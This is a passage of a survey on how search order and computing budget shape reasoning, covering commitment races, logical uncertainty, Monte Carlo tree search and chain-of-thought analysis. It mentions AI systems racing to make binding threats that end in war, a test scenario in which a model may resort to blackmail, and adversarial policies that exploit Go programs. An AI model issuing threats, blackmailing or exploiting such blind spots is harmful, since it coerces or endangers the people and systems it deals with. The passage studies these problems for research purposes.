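Demski also suggests that an agent could consider the same game with less thinking time for both players, and cooperate only if its opponent cooperated in that version, even though they play the full game just once. But behaviour on a small budget can be a poor guide to behaviour on a larger one. For example, two CUPODs cooperate when their proof-length limit k is tiny and defect when it is large.

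Deciding later can be a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Slepnev's game in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. A human who knows this can write 9, because the agent will foresee the 9 and its best reply is 1.

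### Commitment races

If both players can make binding commitments, each would like to commit to 9 before learning what the other has done. If both succeed, both get nothing. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions can end up in races to commit first. They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will therefore tend to adapt to it. "First" here refers to what each agent has learned when it decides, not to clock time.

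This gives each agent a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly because they use different rules for dividing a gain fairly. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war.

One objection is that capable agents would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit if everyone waited, but each would gain by committing a little earlier than the others. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that software can bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and that concern for its reputation may restrain it less. These arguments are informal, unlike the results about DUPOC and CUPOD, and Kokotajlo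 is not certain that the problem is serious.

### Proposed ways out

An updateless agent chooses its policy as if it had learned nothing about its opponent. In the number game, it could decide to write 5 whatever it later discovers, so an opponent that foresaw this would gain nothing by writing 9. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. The agent still has to decide how long to think beforehand, so the race to commit continues. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, adds that an updateless agent's policy depends on the beliefs it starts with, so two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash. Soto has seen no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would converge on the same beliefs or idea of fairness.

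Agents can also commit to conditional policies, as DUPOC does by cooperating only with opponents it can prove will cooperate. In the number game, an agent could write 5 against anyone who writes 5 or less, and accept higher demands only some of the time. Suppose it answers a 6 with a 4 80 percent of the time and a 9 with a 1 half the time, and otherwise writes 5, which leaves both with nothing. The opponent then earns 4.8 on average by writing 6 and 4.5 by writing 9, less than the 5 it could get by writing 5. If the opponent sincerely believes that 6 is its fair share, the two still reach a deal four times out of five.

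This policy deters only opponents that learn of it before they commit. Against an opponent that has already committed to 9, the agent gets 0.5 on average, whereas always giving in would get it 1. Some conditional policies also do badly against other conditional policies. For example, CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC, which defects.

A third proposal is for agents to avoid thinking about each other in detail too soon. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. In the number game, this would protect the agent from a human who writes 9 because they expect to be simulated. But an agent that commits without simulating its opponent may choose a number that clashes with the opponent's. The post's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in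 the argument, and now claims only that the proposal could keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

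## Confidence in statements not yet proved

When DUPOC finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, it defects, however likely cooperation is. A reasoner that cannot settle a question in time can often do better by estimating a probability. Suppose a company's prover runs out of time before determining whether a change to its access rules would leak private files. The company might approve the change if it estimated the chance of a leak at one in a million and reject it if it estimated one in three. The company already has the rules that determine whether the change causes a leak, so its uncertainty comes only from limited computing.

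### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about statements that can be proved but have not been yet. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because an if-then statement with a true conclusion is true. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of the claim too, without calculating the digit.

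*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities that give every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 1 and satisfy P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever PA proves that A and B cannot both be true. If such probabilities were computable, a program could go through all statements in order and accept or reject each one, always keeping the combination of its choices at positive probability. It would produce a consistent extension of PA that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The best alternative that Mercier and colleagues found is a set of probabilities that a program can approach in the limit, although it can never determine how close it is. They consider this useless for finite reasoners.

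A bounded reasoner can start with probabilities, called its prior, that respect only the relations it can check by Boolean algebra, such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. It then learns other relations by proving theorems. Each time it proves one, it rules out the possibilities that contradict the theorem and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with theorems in place of observations.

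### Moving belief with true theorems

Demski found a weakness in this way of learning, which he summed up as "all mathematicians are trollable". Someone who tells the reasoner only true theorems, but chooses which ones and in what order, can raise or lower its belief in many undecided statements as far and as often as they like.

A simpler version of the result, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the prior. A program can calculate it, it obeys Boolean algebra, and it gives every theorem of PA a positive probability. Let x be any statement with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and let P(t|x) be the probability of t given x. The troll first needs a theorem t with P(t|x) ≤ 1/2. The following argument shows that one exists:

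1. Suppose that P(t|x) > 1/2 for every theorem t.
2. If PA refutes a statement s, then "not s" is a theorem, so P(not s|x) > 1/2 and P(s|x) < 1/2.
3. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable statements by calculating P(s|x) and comparing it with 1/2.
4. No program that always gives an answer can do this. For any such program, there is a statement g that means "the program classifies g as refutable". If the program does so, PA can prove g by following the program's steps. If the program classifies g as a theorem, PA can refute g in the same way. The program is wrong about g in both cases.
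5. Therefore, some theorem t has P(t|x) ≤ 1/2.

(If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the argument works for any threshold above 1/2.)

The troll now tells the reasoner "x → t", which is a theorem because t is. This statement is false only when x is true and t is false. Updating on it removes that part of the probability of x and takes nothing from "not x", so the new odds of x are

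P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t|x) · P(x) / P(not x).

The new odds of x are at most half the old odds. The updated probabilities still satisfy the three assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. Ten steps reduce even odds to at most 1 to 1,024, a probability of less than 0.1 percent. To raise belief in x, the troll does the same with "not x".

Suppose the reasoner gives x a probability of 0.5 and t a probability of 0.4 whether or not x is true. Learning "x → t" removes the 0.3 of probability on "x and not t", so the probability of x falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Learning t itself would have left x at 0.5, since the reasoner considers the two unrelated. The troll misleads the reasoner by telling it something true but weaker than what the troll knows.

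The troll can do this even if PA proves x, making the reasoner almost certain that x is false before it finds the proof. If the reasoner never finds a proof or refutation, the troll can keep moving its belief in x up and down forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* recounts that Demski had also shown the reasoner remains trollable if it updates on t being provable rather than on t itself.

### How a reasoner could mislead itself

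Demski mainly worries that a reasoner could do the same thing to itself through its own choice of what to prove next. If it takes all the theorems of PA in any order, t₁, t₂ and so on, and updates on "x → t₁", "x → t₂" and so on without end, its belief in x falls towards zero. These updates leave x only the probability that x and all the theorems are true together, which is zero in a computable prior. Otherwise, a program that drew statements at random from the prior would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent extension of PA, and no program has any chance of doing that.

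A reasoner might come close to following such a list without meaning to. Suppose it plans to work out what follows from x first, and what follows from "not x" afterwards. Each consequence of x it considered doubtful lowers its confidence in x, even if x is true. If its budget runs out before it gets to "not x", it will stop with too little confidence in x. A larger budget might only let it derive more consequences of x.

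Alternating between the two would cancel their effects if every step were the same size, but the size of a step depends on the theorem, so the effects may not cancel. Proving t itself helps more, because a reasoner that already knows t learns nothing new from "x → t".

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

The researcher Sam Eisenstat found a prior that limits how far a troll can push. It treats theorems as messages that arrive in a sequence. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how to build it:

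1. Choose a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Imagine drawing sentences from μ forever, discarding any that contradicts the earlier ones by Boolean algebra.
3. Let the probability of a sentence S be the probability that S turns up anywhere in this sequence.
4. When the nth theorem arrives, update on the fact that the nth sentence in the sequence is this one.

A program can calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. As long as the sentences so far do not decide S, the next draw could be S, with a probability of at least μ(S), or "not S", with a probability of at least μ(not S). Therefore

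μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not S).

For example, if μ gives x and "not x" 10 percent each, belief in x stays between 10 and 90 percent until the theorems prove or disprove x, no matter which theorems arrive or in what order. With an ordinary prior, four of the troll's steps would lower a belief from 50 percent to below 6 percent.

The two priors differ in what the reasoner updates on. Under an ordinary prior, "x → t" is certain to be true if x is false, so the troll can reveal it without making "not x" less likely. Under Eisenstat's prior, the reasoner learns that "x → t" was drawn, say, seventh, which was unlikely whether or not x is true. This can still lower its belief in x, because drawing "not t" later would now refute x. But x always keeps its chance of being drawn next.

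Belief in a statement that never gets decided also converges, and its final value depends on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order. To within 1 percent, the final probability of x depends only on the logical relations within some large finite set of sentences, because the random drawing will almost certainly reach x or "not x" before it reaches any undecided sentence outside that set. A finite set allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some finite time the reasoner has ruled out every combination it ever will. The same theorems in another order eventually rule out the same combinations.

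A weaker kind of trolling remains possible. Since the probabilities in μ sum to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1 percent or more, and the bounds allow belief in any other sentence to fall below 1 percent. A long statement might have a probability of one in a trillion under μ, so the bounds barely constrain belief in it. That belief must eventually settle, but it could swing widely before then.

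Eisenstat's prior also learns little from experience, because it treats each new sentence as another draw from μ, whatever the earlier ones were like. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposes adding randomly chosen programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences, so that the reasoner can learn which patterns hold. Some of these programs could respond to the order of the sentences, which might make the reasoner's probabilities depend on order again. The paper also notes a drawback of requiring full Boolean consistency, which is that the reasoner cannot be uncertain about whether a large 3-SAT formula has a solution, although real reasoners often are.

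### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues modelled belief as a market instead of using strict Bayesian updating. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each day, new theorems arrive and traders buy and sell shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The researchers constructed a program that satisfies this condition for any computable process that supplies theorems, whatever their order.

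The condition rules out endless trolling. If the price of x kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and earn at least 20 cents on every swing. The price must therefore converge. By similar arguments, the limit is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable statement and strictly between the two for every undecidable one, and the limiting probabilities are fully coherent.

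Logical inductors also learn from experience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader could use the pattern to make money. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof of this. For large enough n, a logical inductor is confident by day n that the output on input n will be 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer than n days.

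These guarantees place no limits on what the reasoner believes on any given day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still count as a logical inductor, because changing finitely many days cannot give a trader unlimited profits.

In the program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, the prices on a given day depend on the order in which theorems arrive, the order of the list of traders, and the order in which the program tries possible sets of prices. The kth trader on the list cannot trade before day k, and each place further down the list halves a trader's weight. Moving a trader from 1st place to 21st would divide its weight by about a million. The program sets prices by first-hit acceptance, taking the first set it tries that leaves the traders as a group almost no profit. When several sets would do, the one tried first becomes the day's prices.

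These effects disappear in the limit for statements that PA can prove or refute, but they may be permanent for undecidable statements, because the condition allows more than one limiting probability. In Eisenstat's prior, however, the choice of μ and the set of theorems that eventually arrive determine the limit for undecidable statements too.

A reasoner cannot generally tell when the effects of search order and computing budget have faded. No program can calculate, for every statement and every level below 100 percent, a day after which the reasoner's confidence will stay above that level if the statement is provable, because such a program could be used to determine which statements are provable.

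Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also processes theorems in the order they arrive and does not select what to work on, so it does not answer Demski's question about what a reasoner should prove next.

### Allowing for how evidence was selected

A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead studies estimators that rely on informal arguments about the quantity they estimate. Their estimates depend on which arguments they have received, and someone may have selected those arguments.

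*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this problem with a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. Suppose the box has ten features, each with a 60 percent chance of being favourable if there is a diamond and a 40 percent chance if there is not. The arguer mentions three favourable features. A buyer who starts at even odds and considers only these three will put the chance of a diamond at 77 percent. But if the buyer knows that the arguer would have mentioned every favourable feature, the other seven must be unfavourable, and the chance is 16 percent.

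When someone shows a reasoner the theorem "x → t", the reasoner should update on that person's choice to show it as well as on its truth. If a troll would have shown the theorem whether or not x was true, the reasoner's belief in x should stay the same. Slepnev's malicious proof searcher exploits an agent that ignores this kind of selection.

The buyer can allow for the selection by counting to ten, but a reasoner that receives theorems has to estimate what else the sender could have proved and would have chosen to reveal. Making that estimate may take more computing than the sender used.

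Another limit remains no matter how much a reasoner computes. Suppose a reasoner has computable probabilities that obey Boolean algebra, and is certain that the speaker tells the truth. If it gave positive probability to every consistent list of statements that a program could recite, this would include a list containing all the theorems of PA. It would then have to give positive probability to all these theorems being true together, which no computable prior can do. The reasoner must therefore give zero probability to some simple rules that an honest speaker might be following. Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by assuming that the sentences are random draws from μ, which is wrong whenever a troll is choosing them.

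## Monte Carlo tree search

A program choosing a chess move usually has to estimate how good each move is, as a reasoner has to estimate whether an undecided theorem is true. Search order and budget affect some methods of estimating far more than others.

### Alpha-beta search

Minimax search, the classic method for two-player games, looks a fixed number of turns ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula. As *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains, it then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value among its successors if it is the program's turn and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

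Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the result. *On some improvements to Unbounded Minimax* (2025) credits it with the success of Deep Blue, the first program to beat a world chess champion. Suppose move X guarantees the program a score of 5, and the first reply it examines to move Y would limit its score to 3. Y is then worth at most 3, so the program can skip the other replies. If it had started with Y, it would have had to examine every reply to Y, but it would still have valued the position at 5.

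At a fixed depth, order therefore changes how long the search takes but not the value it returns, though it may affect which of two equally good moves the program plays. With a time limit, order determines how deep the search gets. If every position offers 30 moves, a program that examines 1.6 million final positions can look eight turns ahead with the best possible order, but only four with the worst. *Minibal* (2026) notes that good ordering can greatly increase the depth a program reaches with the same computation. *Research Re* (2024) points out that looking further ahead generally improves decisions, so a program that examines promising moves first will usually play better.

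### Searching by sampling

Minimax did badly at Go because Go has far more moves per turn than chess and no one had a good formula for scoring its positions. Monte Carlo tree search handles both problems. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it differs from minimax by exploring some branches more than others, evaluating positions by sampling, and averaging the results instead of taking the highest or lowest.

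The search repeats four steps, which Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban (2016), in *Monte Carlo Connection Prover*, adapted to theorem proving for the first time:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the tree of positions examined so far until reaching one with an untried move.
2. Simulation: make that move and play on, often at random, to get a result.
3. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
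4. Backpropagation: include the result in the average of every position on the path.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average or the most visits.

The best-known selection rule is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the move's average result, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. On the opponent's turns, the search selects the move with the lowest Q − c√(ln N / n). The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves. It keeps growing while a move waits, so every move eventually gets another visit. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move in the limit. In the prover that Färber and colleagues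 built, the bonus ensures that the search never abandons a possible proof for good, much as selecting old clauses does in a given-clause prover.

Programs modelled on AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi, add a neural network. The network estimates the value of a position, which replaces random play, and gives each move a prior probability P. The selection rule is then roughly

Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

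so the search tries moves with a high prior first. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, use a version of this rule to choose steps in formal proofs.

### A larger budget changes the move

Suppose a player can make move A or move B. B is worth 0.5. The opponent has ten possible replies to A. Nine of them leave the player with 0.667, but the tenth, the refutation, wins at once for the opponent and leaves the player with 0. Random replies would make A worth 0.6 on average, but a good opponent will play the refutation, so B is better.

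The table shows what UCT does with c = 0.5 if it tries the refutation after the other nine replies. For simplicity, each visit to a reply returns its exact value.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Of which to the refutation | Average for A | Visits to B | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 4 | A |
| 19 | 11 | 2 | 0.55 | 8 | A |
| 50 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 35 | B |
| 100 | 17 | 8 | 0.35 | 83 | B |

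After ten visits to A, the search has tried every reply once and A's average is 0.6. The simulated opponent then keeps choosing the refutation, and each visit lowers the average. It reaches 0.5 after 20 simulations, and B is ahead from about 25 onwards.

If the search tried the refutation first, A's average would start at 0 and climb to 0.6 by the tenth visit. The recommendation would change from B to A and back to B, so a medium budget would do worse than a tiny one.

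A bad prior can delay the switch to B. Suppose a network gives the refutation a prior of 0.1 percent and divides the rest equally among the other nine replies, and the search values an untried reply the same as those it has tried. While all the replies look equally good, the search visits them in proportion to their priors, so it first tries the refutation after about 1,000 visits to A. By then A's average contains about 1,000 results of 0.667, and the search needs about 330 visits to the refutation to bring that average down to 0.5. A minimax search would have lowered A's value to 0 as soon as it reached the refutation.

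If the refutation had a prior of zero, the search would never try it. This can happen when a language model proposes the possible steps, because a step it never proposes cannot enter the tree.

### Lucky and unlucky starts

UCT generally needs many samples to correct a misleading average. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman measured this weakness in artificial games in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012). The player could force a win by going left on the first move and making one more correct choice later. Going right looked better on average but lost against good play. Because the first few samples were noisy, UCT sometimes explored the left branch first and sometimes the right.

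When the player's winning plan was short and the opponent's was long, UCT took an average of 560 iterations to settle on the win after a lucky start and 3,800 after an unlucky one. When both plans were long, it took about 30,000 after a lucky start and 33,000 after an unlucky one, so the start made little relative difference. UCT eventually found the win in both cases, but with a budget of 1,000 iterations, its success when the player's plan was short would have depended on luck.

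*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a much worse case, in which a single player makes up to 20 choices in a row. Stopping at the first choice pays 0.95, stopping at the second pays 0.90, and so on, but a player who never stops gets 1. Each step along the best path looks worse than the one before until the end. If the search tries stopping first at every choice, even a version of UCT that explores more than usual needs over 10^156,837 rounds to find the reward of 1, and ordinary UCT takes longer still. If the search tried continuing first, it would find that reward in the first round.

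The example is contrived, but it shows that a guarantee about the limit can be useless for any feasible computing budget. Coquelin and Munos also give a safer version with larger bonuses, but it samples the first moves almost evenly for a long time, even when one is obviously better.

### Search traps

Move A in the earlier example gives the opponent a short forced win. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) call such a move a search trap in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, and they grade traps by the length of the win. Using positions from 200 grandmaster chess games, they found that about 12 percent of positions after 47 turns offered the player a move into a trap of level 5 or less.

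A trap should have a value close to −1, which means a certain loss. The researchers let UCT examine as many positions as minimax would need to find each trap. On a board with a level-1 trap, UCT valued the trap at −0.250 and its preferred move at −0.083, so the two were at least distinguishable. On a board with a level-7 trap, the values were +0.004 and +0.011.

They then started UCT inside the trap, so every simulation passed through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The value of a level-3 trap fell quickly to −1, but the values of level-5 and level-7 traps generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70 percent of its time searching deeper than the opponent's win. The larger budget went mostly into long continuations that a competent opponent would never allow.

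Sudden losses of this kind are rare in Go, where players win by gradually surrounding territory. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why UCT succeeded at Go while minimax remained better at chess. However, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that AlphaZero-style programs later used learned priors and values to reach superhuman strength at chess as well.

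### When more search makes decisions worse

In the 1980s, researchers studying minimax discovered artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves, which they named lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in UCT.

In these games, every position is a win for one side or the other. If the side to move is losing, all its moves lose. If it is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. At γ = 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

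Suppose γ = 1 and every position offers two moves. The table shows how many of the positions that can follow the player's move are wins for the player, depending on whether that move was right.

| Further turns | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 65.63% |

The difference halves with every turn. If the search explores evenly, about half the positions examined are at the deepest level, where the difference is smallest. A deeper tree therefore makes the averages for the two moves harder to tell apart. Minimax does not average, so it would not have this problem if it knew which side was winning in each position.

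Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that in games with γ = 1, UCT does little better than guessing, even with a correct judgment of who is winning in every position it visits. The proof requires c to be at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), where N is the total number of positions searched. For N = 10,000 this is about 233,000, far above the 0.4 that Ramanujan and colleagues used for chess.

In experiments, the problem appeared at far lower values of c. The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 iterations. To imitate an imperfect evaluation, they sampled each position's score from those the chess program Stockfish gave to real winning or losing positions. At γ = 1, more search made UCT choose the right move less often for every value of c, number of moves per turn and source of scores they tried. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when c was high and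 there were many moves per turn. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search had similar trouble with these imperfect scores, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more.

### How common the pathology is

Chess programs generally improve when they look further ahead, and faster hardware was a key reason for Deep Blue's success. This holds even though many chess positions have high critical rates. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated the rates for tens of thousands of positions and found rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of them. The artificial games have the same critical rate everywhere, whereas later in a chess game most positions have a rate close to either 0 or 1.

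Dana Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology was not widespread in real games, though they found it in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game kalah. It was worst in games with many possible moves per turn, coarse scoring and little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions. In most real games, a player who is winning now will probably still be winning a few moves later, which makes a deeper search more informative. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT behaves pathologically in any real application, and recommend that users plot its performance against its computing budget before relying on it.

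*Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a Pokémon-playing program that ranked 33rd in the world. Its developers found that it made worse decisions when it looked too many turns ahead. For each turn, the program has to guess the opponent's choices, hidden information and random events, and these guesses build on one another. It still needs to look ahead, so the developers had to find the right number of turns.

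### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

More search also does not fully correct a network's blind spots. Researchers trained opponents to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. These opponents lead it into unusual positions that it misjudges but that amateurs can learn to handle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that more search made KataGo more robust, but that it still misjudged some of these positions at very large search budgets. The paper concludes that search alone is unlikely to solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

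*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for programs trained to resist such attacks. The defences worked well against known opponents, but newly trained opponents still won with variations of the attacks, though less often when the program searched more. A search budget that is more than enough to beat the best human players can therefore be too small for positions chosen to exploit the program.

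### Tree search over reasoning steps

Researchers have also applied tree search to language models, where each move is a sentence or a step of reasoning. Ugadiarov and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style search with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Average accuracy was 56.0 percent with a small budget, 56.7 percent with a medium one and 53.6 percent with a large one, which used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem.

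In the wrong answers they examined, the search had concentrated on a few steps and neglected better alternatives, and this became worse at larger budgets. This is the opposite of the even exploration in Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof. They addressed the problem mainly by dividing the budget in advance. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, for example, the search gives each candidate one simulation, drops the worse half, gives the other four two simulations each, and then gives the best two four each. With the new method, accuracy rose from 55.1 to 57.9 and then 58.4 percent as the budget grew, without any change to the model.

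A very small budget can also end a search before it reaches any answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two search methods with small Llama models in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*. With 3,000 tokens per problem, a Monte Carlo method failed to reach any answer on 71 to 74 percent of the problems in MATH500, a harder mathematics test. With 10,000 tokens, it failed on about 30 percent. The second method saved tokens by merging similar lines of reasoning and permanently discarding the unexplored branches of one of them. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it reached an answer on about 42 percent of problems whatever the budget, because it usually ran out of branches to explore.

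One reason standard Monte Carlo tree search runs out of tokens is that it does not adjust to its budget until it has to stop. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a problem on which the standard search was still opening new branches near the root late in the run and never reached a correct answer. A version that explored widely at first and then concentrated on a few branches solved the problem with the same 20,000 tokens. In this version, as in Vampire's limited resource strategy, the budget determines what the search explores as well as when it stops.

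Diffusion language models can fill in the parts of a text in any order, and *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose the order. On MATH500, raising the number of simulations from 30 to 270 improved accuracy by less than 2 percent. Raising the exploration constant improved it much more and took less computation.

### Tree search over formal proofs

A wider search can also find fewer formal proofs. Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial proofs at each stage. Their system solved 16 of 30 hard problems when it kept 32 partial proofs and generated six possible next steps for each. It solved 12 when it generated eight steps for each instead, and 10 when it kept 64 partial proofs and generated six steps for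 each.

The failed runs at the wider settings ended before reaching their time or tree-size limits, so they had not run out of budget. The researchers think the extra branches drew the search away from the valid proofs. If so, the search was selecting on a flawed score, because the bad branches must have scored better than the good ones to displace them. But with only 30 problems, chance may explain part of the difference.

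As with Vampire's restarts, starting again can help more than continuing an unsuccessful search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) presents tree search as a way to stop an agent from anchoring on its first attempt. In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested how much new branches help with proofs about cryptography. In their system, a language model writes a proof step by step and can go back to earlier steps. If it gets stuck, a separate program can start another agent from an earlier point, with information about which attempts failed.

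One agent was enough for easy lemmas, but additional agents raised the success rate on the two harder kinds from 67 to 90 percent. The system solved 82 percent of all lemmas in the first 15 minutes with or without the additional agents. The difference appeared only later, so a test with a 15-minute limit would have found no benefit. The gain came mainly from cases where the first agent had stopped working altogether and another finished the proof, so it reflects protection against breakdowns as well as better exploration.

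## A single chain of thought

A language model writing a single chain of thought follows one path from beginning to end, whereas a tree search can return to an earlier position and try a different move. The model can write that an earlier step was wrong and try something else, but the earlier text stays in its input and can still affect what comes next.

### One token at a time

At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything it has written so far. It chooses one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole chain t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for a question x is therefore

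P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each token in a chain of thought affects the probabilities of all later tokens, which makes the process path-dependent. Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra 70 percent of the time and with a diagram 30 percent of the time. It reaches the right answer in 90 percent of the chains that start with algebra and 20 percent of those that start with a diagram. Its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 percent before it writes anything, and either 90 or 20 percent once it has chosen how to start.

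Researchers can measure such effects by resampling, which means fixing the chain up to some point, generating the rest many times and counting how often each answer appears. An opening matters if it leads to different answers than other openings do, or to a different success rate than the model achieves from scratch. A 69 percent success rate after one opening would not show that the opening affected the result if every other opening led to the same rate. The method also works for decisions, such as whether a model in a test scenario resorts to blackmail.

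A method that uses less compute is to cut the chain off, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and see what the model writes next. This forced answer is the one the model would produce if it had to stop there, whereas resampling lets it finish its reasoning first.

### The order of the premises

The order of information in a question can also affect the chain of thought. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues gave models facts about a person and rules with made-up words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a step-by-step proof. They changed only the order of the rules. The table shows how often each model wrote a fully valid proof when the proof required 12 rules.

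| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Rules in an unrelated order | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The models tended to use the rules in the order the prompt listed them, so the prompt's order in effect became the search order. When the next rule needed a fact they did not yet have, they often invented it.

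Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school math problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94 to 85 percent. The drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the researchers could use orders that a program had found by searching for ones that made a model fail.

These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. A model that writes a long chain can restate the rules in a more useful order before applying them. Order still affects some newer models in other ways. For example, question order changed the DeepSeek-V4 models' scores in the exam experiment by Fan and colleagues, probably because the models allocated their shared budget badly.

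### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of a chain of thought to find out when a model settles on its final answer. They tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They left out problems that a model could solve without reasoning, and chains that raised the model's confidence by less than 50 percentage points.

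They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence in its forced answer. Every chain has such a sentence by definition, so the important finding is the size of the rise, which in gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the next largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed closer to its final level than to its level without reasoning.

The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in Gemma's chains and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b's, depending on the task. Its position depended more on the model than on the task.

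Before the boundary, a model often held a confident guess that it later abandoned. When gpt-oss-20b did this on mathematics problems, its chains were more than twice as long as when it went straight to its final answer. Separate chains for the same problem mostly passed through the same guesses. Truncation would occur if the budget ran out at one of these guesses, because the model would then give an answer that it would have changed with more time.

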